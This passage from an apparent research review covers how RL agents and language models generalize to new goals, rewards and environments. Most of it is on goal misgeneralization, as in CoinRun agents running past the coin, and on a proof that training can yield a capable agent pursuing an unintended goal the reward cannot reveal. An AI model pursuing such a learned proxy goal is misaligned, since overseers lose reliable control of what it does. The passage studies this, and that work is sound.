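Anand and colleagues tested new goals on a simulated robot arm. When the task stayed the same and only the target position was new, both agents succeeded every time or nearly every time. New tasks, each with its own reward function, were much harder. After training on ten tasks, the Q-learning agent succeeded at unfamiliar ones 6.8 per cent of the time and MuZero 26.5 per cent. After training on 45 tasks, the figures were 10.8 and 17.7 per cent. MuZero's lower score after 45 tasks doesn't show that variety did harm. Training lasted 50 million frames in both cases, so MuZero had much less practice at each of the 45 tasks. The two benchmarks also hold out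 different tasks for the test.

Still, MuZero failed at most new tasks even though the arm moved as before. Its model also predicts rewards, which it had learned from the old tasks, so its search could pursue the wrong goal. Further training on the new tasks helped both agents, but MuZero's model gave it only a modest advantage. Anand and colleagues suggest that exploration may be the main obstacle at that stage, because an agent that knows the dynamics must still discover what earns reward. Their other hypotheses include a model biased towards the old tasks and a memory of only 15 frames.

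The hypothesis would explain why PLDM performed so much better on its new goal. Sobal and colleagues changed the planner's cost function themselves, so PLDM did not have to learn what to avoid. A supplied planner can transfer well when it is given the new goal but badly when the goal is hidden, and better planning would not fix the second problem.

### A reward that changes in one place

A revaluation test removes the need to search for the new reward, because the experimenter places the agent right beside it. van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) built one for artificial agents in *The LoCA Regret* (LoCA stands for "local change adaptation"). The world has two exits, worth 4 and 2, and the agent first trains everywhere. The reward at the better exit then drops from 4 to 1, and the agent trains while confined to a small zone around that exit. Finally, it starts from elsewhere. In their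 grid of 25 × 4 squares, with a discount factor of 0.97, reaching the better exit is worth up to 22 extra steps, so changing that one reward reverses the best route from most of the grid.

An agent that learned a one-step model of this grid and planned with it thoroughly went to the right exit immediately. Van Seijen and colleagues then measured how much extra training other agents needed, in steps weighted by how often the agent failed. In a task where a weak car must rock its way up a hill, MuZero needed 2,240 weighted steps at its best setting, while a learner with cached values needed 7,300. MuZero clearly made some use of its model, but the researchers had expected a successful planner to come closer to zero on such a simple task.

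Part of the reason may be that a learned model can depend on the habits of the agent that learned it. In the grid, the researchers compared models that predicted one, two or five steps ahead. Predictions over several steps depend on what the agent usually does next, as the successor representation does. The five-step model was the best on a single task learned from scratch, but after the local change it needed 34,770 steps, compared with 1,680 for the one-step model.

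Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, reduced the test to pass or fail. An agent passes if it comes close to the best possible reward from starting points throughout the world while training only near the changed exit. Even with a correct one-step model, an agent failed if it recalculated values only for the places it was visiting. Its model included the exit's new reward of 1, but the agent never used it to update the values of distant starting points. An almost identical agent that recalculated values for randomly chosen places passed.

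Wan and colleagues also tested two well-known agents that learn models with neural networks. PlaNet searches through sequences of actions before it moves, while DreamerV2 uses its model to generate imagined experience for training a policy. Both controlled a simulated two-part arm with two targets, and both failed after the reward at one target fell. Such agents train their models on samples of past experience stored in a *replay buffer*. Outdated rewards left in the buffer kept the model's estimate for the changed target too high. Clearing the buffer corrected that estimate, but the network then lost what it had learned about rewards everywhere else, including at the other target.

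*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) resolves this dilemma with a buffer in which each new experience replaces the oldest one from the same neighbourhood. This removes outdated rewards but keeps experiences from distant places. A separate network determines the neighbourhoods by learning from random exploration which states are a step apart. With this buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a simpler agent all came close to the best possible reward after the change. In a small grid world, the simpler agent did so with about 26,000 stored experiences, whereas with an ordinary buffer of 1.8 million it adapted only briefly before getting worse.

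PlaNet therefore failed mostly because of its world model. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested the repair only on changed rewards, and they point out that changed dynamics would alter which states are neighbours, so the agent would have to keep relearning that too.

All these agents had experienced only one set of rewards before the change. The experiments show that a model and a planner are not enough for quick revaluation, but they don't show how agents would perform after practising on many such changes.

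### One language model in four text worlds

The agents so far knew nothing before training, but a language model starts with a great deal of knowledge, and the usual worry is that training it in one environment will damage its skills in others. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning in one text environment at a time, then tested it in three others. In WebShop, the model looks for a product that fits a request. In ALFWorld it does household chores, in SciWorld it carries out laboratory experiments, and in Sokoban it solves single-box boards described by coordinates.

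The table shows the percentage of tasks that the model completed in environments other than those it had just trained in. For each training environment, it also gives the average length of the descriptions and the average number of steps the starting model took per attempt.

| Trained in | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
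| Starting model | – | – | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | – |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 20.0 | 34.0 | – | 13.0 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 17.0 | – | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | – | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Every score is below the starting model's, so "better transfer" here means a smaller loss. Scores fell least after training on SciWorld and Sokoban. Liu and colleagues attribute this to long descriptions that the model has to sift for useful facts, and to tasks that need long plans. Realism mattered less, since training on Sokoban's abstract box puzzles preserved more skill in SciWorld's laboratory than training on ALFWorld's realistic chores did.

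Four environments are too few to establish much about two properties, description length and steps. Ranked by how well they preserved other skills, the environments are SciWorld, Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld. Of the 24 possible orders, 9 match this ranking at least as well as the order by description length does, and 5 match it at least as well as the order by steps does. Adding the two rankings together improves the match, but one in six possible orders would still do as well. Liu and colleagues also chose these two properties after seeing the results, and they call their evidence indicative, not conclusive.

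The measure of planning is also doubtful because it counts every failed attempt as 50 steps. If the starting model failed as often in those attempts as it did in the table, failures account for about 43 of Sokoban's 44 steps and 39 of ALFWorld's 42. The successful attempts would then average about 7 steps in Sokoban and 13 in ALFWorld, which is the opposite of what the label suggests. Perhaps hard tasks preserve other skills, whether or not they need long plans.

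The model's earlier training also had a large effect. The starting model in the table had first learned from example transcripts of every environment except Sokoban, and after Sokoban training it completed 34.0 per cent of WebShop tasks. A version that had not learned from the transcripts fell from 34.4 to 15.0 per cent after the same training. By comparison, the choice of training environment changes the WebShop score in the table by only about five points.

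Their experiment with added text is better evidence, because it deliberately changes one thing. In half of the training episodes, the researchers inserted irrelevant facts into the descriptions, such as the colour of a wall. The task, actions and rewards stayed the same, so this is a change in appearance, made through text. Across both versions of the model, success in other environments rose in 11 of 15 comparisons, fell in three and stayed the same in one. The average gain was 2.8 percentage points. The largest gains were close to ten points, but in all but one case the model still did about as well as before training or worse. The inserted text made descriptions both longer and more varied, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped. Either way, a model that learns to skip irrelevant sentences gains only invariance.

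Liu and colleagues also switched off the model's written reasoning in both training and testing. In Sokoban, the version in the table then improved by 60.7 points with training, compared with 35.7 points when it reasoned in writing. But its success rate in ALFWorld afterwards was only 9.2 per cent, compared with 20.0 per cent with written reasoning. So the model could learn a planning puzzle well without writing out a plan, but what it learned was less useful elsewhere. The scores are consistent with either internal planning or shortcuts for boards with one box. Some of the drop in ALFWorld may also have come from taking the test without written reasoning.

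### Practice under one rule and one look

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested both changed rules and changed appearances on one model, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. In a card game, the model had to use arithmetic to make 24 from the values of four cards. It trained with jacks, queens and kings all worth 10, then played with them worth 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, it trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". The appearance tests changed the cards from black to red and the streets from New York to other cities.

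Chu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers. The table shows results after the change, as the percentage of correct steps in the rows on directions and the percentage of solved puzzles in the rows on cards.

| Change at test | Before further training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
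| New card values, in text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| New card values, in pictures | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| New direction words, in text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| New direction words, in pictures | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Red cards | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Other cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

After every change, reinforcement learning helped and training the model to copy answers did harm. The most striking case was the new direction words, where the model that had copied answers got almost every step wrong, presumably because it kept giving compass directions.

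The gains look larger for new appearances than for new rules, but the rows start from different levels and involve different tasks, so they don't show that new appearances are easier to handle. A new city also changes more than appearance, because it has a new street plan as well as new buildings. No model trained on several rules or several appearances, so the experiment compares two ways of training without variation and doesn't show what variation would have added to either.

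Reinforcement learning failed completely in the card game when the model had not first learned the answer format by copying, and it couldn't rescue a model that had copied for too long. The model could revise its answer after feedback from a checker. Success under the new card values rose by 5.99 points when training allowed ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 points with one round. Chu and colleagues take this as a sign that checking is important for generalization, and trying again after an error is a useful skill under any rule.

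*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) notes that copying examples from a stronger model can sometimes match or beat reinforcement learning.

### A supplied planner and a learned one

The experiments differ in so many ways that their scores can't go on one scale, but their designs can be set side by side.

| Study | Varied in training | New at test | Built-in planner? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
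| Sobal and colleagues | Goals in one maze | Goals in the same maze | In one of six methods | All succeed at least 97% of the time |
| Sobal and colleagues | Goals and 5 to 40 layouts | Unseen layouts | In one of six methods | Only the planner is reliable |
| Sobal and colleagues | Goals in two fixed rooms | Avoiding a pursuer | In one of two methods | The planner escapes more often |
| Anand and colleagues | 500 levels per game | Unseen levels | In MuZero | 0.50, against 0.36 without a model and 0.45 with a model but no planning |
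| Anand and colleagues | 10 or 45 robot tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | In MuZero | 26.5% against 6.8%, and 17.7% against 10.8% |
| Wan and colleagues | Nothing in the rewards | One reward falls | In PlaNet; DreamerV2 trains a policy with its model | Both fail |
| Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues | Nothing in the rewards | One reward falls | As above, with a new replay buffer | Both adapt |
| Liu and colleagues | Tasks in one text environment | Three other environments | No | Success usually falls, but less with irrelevant text in training |
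| Chu and colleagues | Neither rule nor look | A new rule or look | No | Reinforcement learning helps, copying harms |

In the rows with a built-in planner, the designers supplied the search. In Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, this means the agent received its $x$ bits of search without training having to use the $f(x)$ bits of optimization needed to find them. If such an agent does better, planning would be useful in that environment, but the result is not evidence that training would produce a planner there.

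Planning was very useful in Sobal and colleagues' mazes, but none of the five methods trained without a planner on the same recordings learned anything that worked reliably in new mazes. Forty mazes are too few to show that new layouts can't produce planning. The Sokoban networks that did learn to plan had 900,000 levels and rewards for partial success, while the maze agents had only recordings of random movement.

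It is also risky to infer the opposite from PLDM's poor result in the two rooms, that training does not reward planning when the world is fixed. PLDM planned with an imperfect model, and a better planner might have matched HILP. The 97 to 100 per cent scores in the fixed maze are better evidence, because they leave almost no room for any planner to improve on them.

A more direct experiment would use one network with no built-in planner and enough computation to develop one. One copy would train on thousands of goals in a single maze, another on thousands of mazes with one kind of goal, and a third on thousands of repainted versions of one maze, all for the same number of episodes. Revaluation tests and probes of the kind Bush and colleagues used could then show which copies had learned to plan. Some of the first copy's goals would need to have several stages, because single destinations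 alone would make its task unfairly easy.

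## Which goal a learned planner ends up pursuing

A network that learned to plan by training on thousands of new mazes would also have learned a goal. Training can't distinguish between two goals that call for the same behaviour in every training episode. Whether such pairs of goals exist depends on what the designer varied between episodes.

### A goal in the weights and a goal in the input

Suppose the corridors change before every episode, but the reward is always at exit X, which is always in the top right corner under a green lamp. Nobody tells the agent its goal, so the network has to store one in its weights. "Reach exit X", "reach the top right corner" and "reach the green lamp" all earn the full reward. Training on new layouts can teach the agent to find routes, but it doesn't determine which of these goals the agent will pursue.

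If the reward moves at random among three exits and the caretaker announces the correct one each time, the agent earns more by using the announcement. But if exit X is always in the top right corner, the agent may still learn that "X" means that corner.

Better planning doesn't ensure that an agent pursues the intended goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers two goals that have the same optimal policies throughout training but conflict badly outside training. It proves that training may produce a capable agent with a correct model of the world and the wrong goal. Everything that agent does in training is also optimal for the intended goal, so the reward gives no reason to reject it. The proof doesn't show how likely this outcome is.

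### A coin at the end of every level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave an early demonstration of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the intended one. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Each level has a new layout, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

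An agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it often, so the share of coins it collects can be misleading. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.1 per cent of levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from avoiding monsters and lava.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agents missed it much less often, and more random placement helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for an agent to go after coins anywhere. Mazes with cheese in the top right corner needed more variation. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear at various places near the corner, agents kept using the corner as a guide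 until that region was quite large.

An agent can also learn to pursue a useful step towards the intended goal as if it were the goal itself. In another of their games, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of the keys.

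Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralization requires training diverse enough to make the agent competent. Varying the layout provides that diversity and also makes planning worth learning. If the reward stays in one place while the layout varies, training is likely to produce an agent that is skilled at reaching the wrong goal.

### Levels that separate two goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why moving the cheese away from the corner in a small share of training levels may not be enough to prevent a policy from learning to go to the corner. Suppose the total reward in a level is between 0 and 1, and one training level in a hundred has its cheese elsewhere. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 reward per level on average. Real training stops at a policy that is only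 approximately optimal, so if it can stop anywhere within 0.02 of the best average, it may stop at this one.

Their alternative is to train against the worst case, measured by regret (the expected reward lost compared with the best policy). An adversary picks the mix of levels where the policy's average regret is highest, and training tries to minimize that regret. If the policy always goes to the corner, the adversary picks levels with the cheese elsewhere, and average regret can rise from 0.01 to nearly 1. A policy that sees the whole level can in principle have zero regret on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 0.02 of that minimum has an average regret of at most 0.02 on every mix of levels, including one where the cheese is never in the corner.

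Practical versions of this method have to find the levels that separate the goals and estimate the regret. In the corner task, ordinary training on random levels produced the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of levels had the cheese outside the corner. When a dish, rather than the corner, marked the cheese's usual place, ordinary training needed only about 1 per cent of levels with the cheese away from the dish. All the regret-based methods worked at 1 per cent in the corner task. The strongest one worked even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals, but it relied on an exact calculation of the best possible score.

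Without that calculation, the same method did worse than ordinary training in a version of the keys-and-chests game. It estimated the best possible score in a level from the highest score the agent had reached there, and agents rarely scored well by chance where chests were scarce. The methods also need a way to reach levels that separate the goals and a correct reward in those levels, both of which Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume.

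### Why new paint leaves the goal open

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies the reverse problem, in which an observer watches an optimal agent and tries to work out its reward function. In a single environment, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Some differ only in their units, as dollars and cents do, and no experiment can tell those apart. Others would produce different behaviour in other environments, so the observer can tell them apart by changing where actions lead. If the observer can choose any transitions, a small number of environments is enough. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition for a given set of environments to identify the reward.

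Likewise, training can favour one goal over another only where the two require different actions. In the original maze, "reach exit X" and "go through room A's first door" require the same moves. If the caretaker makes that door lead to Y and room B's door lead to X, an agent trying to reach X should go right, while one trying to go through room A's first door should go left. Repainting room A, however often, doesn't change the best route, so both goals still require the same moves.

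Repainting helps if one of the goals is about appearance. If the lamp above X has a new colour in every episode, "reach the green lamp" stops earning the reward, because reaching the green lamp no longer means reaching X. New layouts likewise help only if they separate the goals. The CoinRun agents trained on many layouts, but the coin was at the end of the level in all of them.

### What decides between goals that training leaves tied

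When the training rewards fit more than one goal equally well, other features of training determine which goal the agent pursues. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the task and concluded that the agents detect the goal through one colour channel of the image. The choice of channel is arbitrary, and repeating the same training with a different random seed can change the agent's preference.

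Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents' preferences usually depended more on shape than colour. They trained 108 agents in new mazes, either on one goal object throughout or on one object and then another, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. In about 90 per cent of held-out pairs, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would reach more often. They trained each agent with only one seed, so the pattern across agents is more reliable than any one agent's preference.

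Goals from the first stage persisted after the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises the values of the current goal's features until they sum to a target. Suppose the target is 4 and all features learn equally fast. Training on a red cross gives 2 to "red" and 2 to "cross". A black cross is already worth 2, so training on it adds only 1 to "black" and 1 to "cross". A red ring is now worth 2 and a black ring 1, so the agent prefers the red ring, even though its latest goal was black. Changing the goal between stages of training may therefore add a new goal without removing the old one.

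Earlier training can also influence which goal a language model pursues when its fine-tuning examples fit more than one. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens (pieces of words) about a document called the Charter, then fine-tuned it on examples where following the Charter and maximizing profit always led to the same action. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the Charter 90 per cent of the time. Researchers at Anthropic fine-tuned two models on identical statements of preference about cheese. One had first been trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by pro-America values. Each model generalized to the value in its own documents. A trainer can therefore sometimes settle an ambiguous goal by describing it, though *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* found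 that this worked less well for behaviour that was only described, with no direct examples.

### Goals that the agent ignores or misreads

Giving the agent its goal as an input helps only if the input contains something the agent can't predict from the scene. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LangForce* on a vision-language-action model, which controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. They trained one version with the instructions and one without. The table gives success rates on the four parts of LIBERO, a standard robot benchmark.

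| Part of the benchmark | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three parts, each scene always comes with the same task, so the robot can infer the task from the picture. In the last, several tasks share one scene. Lian and colleagues express the difference with an inequality for the instruction $\ell$, the action $a$ and the view $v$:

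$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v).$$

The left side is the information the action gives about the instruction beyond what the view gives. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the view. If a maze comes with three equally likely exits, this uncertainty is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. If each maze always comes with the same named exit, the uncertainty is zero, and an agent that ignores the name does no worse.

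Many robot models largely ignore the instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) tested three models on new instructions in familiar scenes. OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in 4.7 per cent of attempts and the object from the scene's usual task in 83.6 per cent. The best of the three, $\pi_{0.5}$, touched the requested object in 30.8 per cent and the usual one in 65.6 per cent.

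An agent can read its goal and still misunderstand it. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked six models for a different object in a familiar scene. Three went to the location for the scene's usual task. The other three, including $\pi_{0.5}$, used the instruction but treated the object's name as the name of a place, mostly going to where that object had been in training.

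In $\pi_{0.5}$, the instruction had both meanings, "go to the requested object" and "go to that object's usual place". When the researchers moved the object, the robot reached it in 29 of 200 attempts. The instruction affects the robot's movements both directly and through the network's processing of the image. Blocking the effect through the image reduced the successes from 29 to 0, while blocking the direct effect raised them to 64. When the object was in its usual place, blocking the direct effect made almost no difference, because both meanings led to the same spot.

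*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a similar case. One model, GR00T-N1.6, had learned to fetch a red object that was always the lower of two. When the objects were rearranged and it was asked for one by colour, it picked the right one only 5 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. According to the paper, the word "red" had come to trigger a downward movement.

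The other goals an agent is trained on affect how it interprets an ambiguous one. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) taught agents the word "dax" using only black pencils, then asked for a dax when the choice was between objects such as a blue pencil and a black fork. Agents that had also learned eight colour words and eight shape words tended to choose by colour, while agents that had learned 20 shape words and no colour words tended to choose by shape. Both groups had learned to obey "dax" in training, where it could have meant either the colour or the shape. To teach an agent that "X" means an exit and not a corner, a designer has to move the exit as well as vary which goal the agent is told to pursue.

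### A wrong goal is not evidence of search

An agent that runs skilfully past the coin may be a planner with the wrong objective, but a rule such as "keep right and jump over obstacles" would produce much the same behaviour. In the platform game that Cherepanov and colleagues used, an agent following a similar rule often reached the end without using the screen. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization and that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization.

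Their formal definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't require search either. It compares how probable an agent's path would be if the agent were seeking some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were following an arbitrary policy. In a small grid, a path to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-seeking. A table with one stored direction for each square could produce the same path and get the same probability.

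One of their experiments counts against a simple kind of search. The CoinRun agent trained with a *critic*, a part of the network that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made that wall passable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. An agent that searched for the positions with the highest estimates would have stopped at the wall or come back. The CoinRun agent could still have been planning towards some other internal objective, such as getting as far right as possible. Settling that would take evidence from inside the network, like the evidence from the Sokoban networks.

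The difference between following a fixed routine and planning matters when circumstances change. If the caretaker blocks the usual way to the top right corner, an agent with a fixed routine may get stuck before it reaches the wrong goal, but a planner with the same goal can find another way there.
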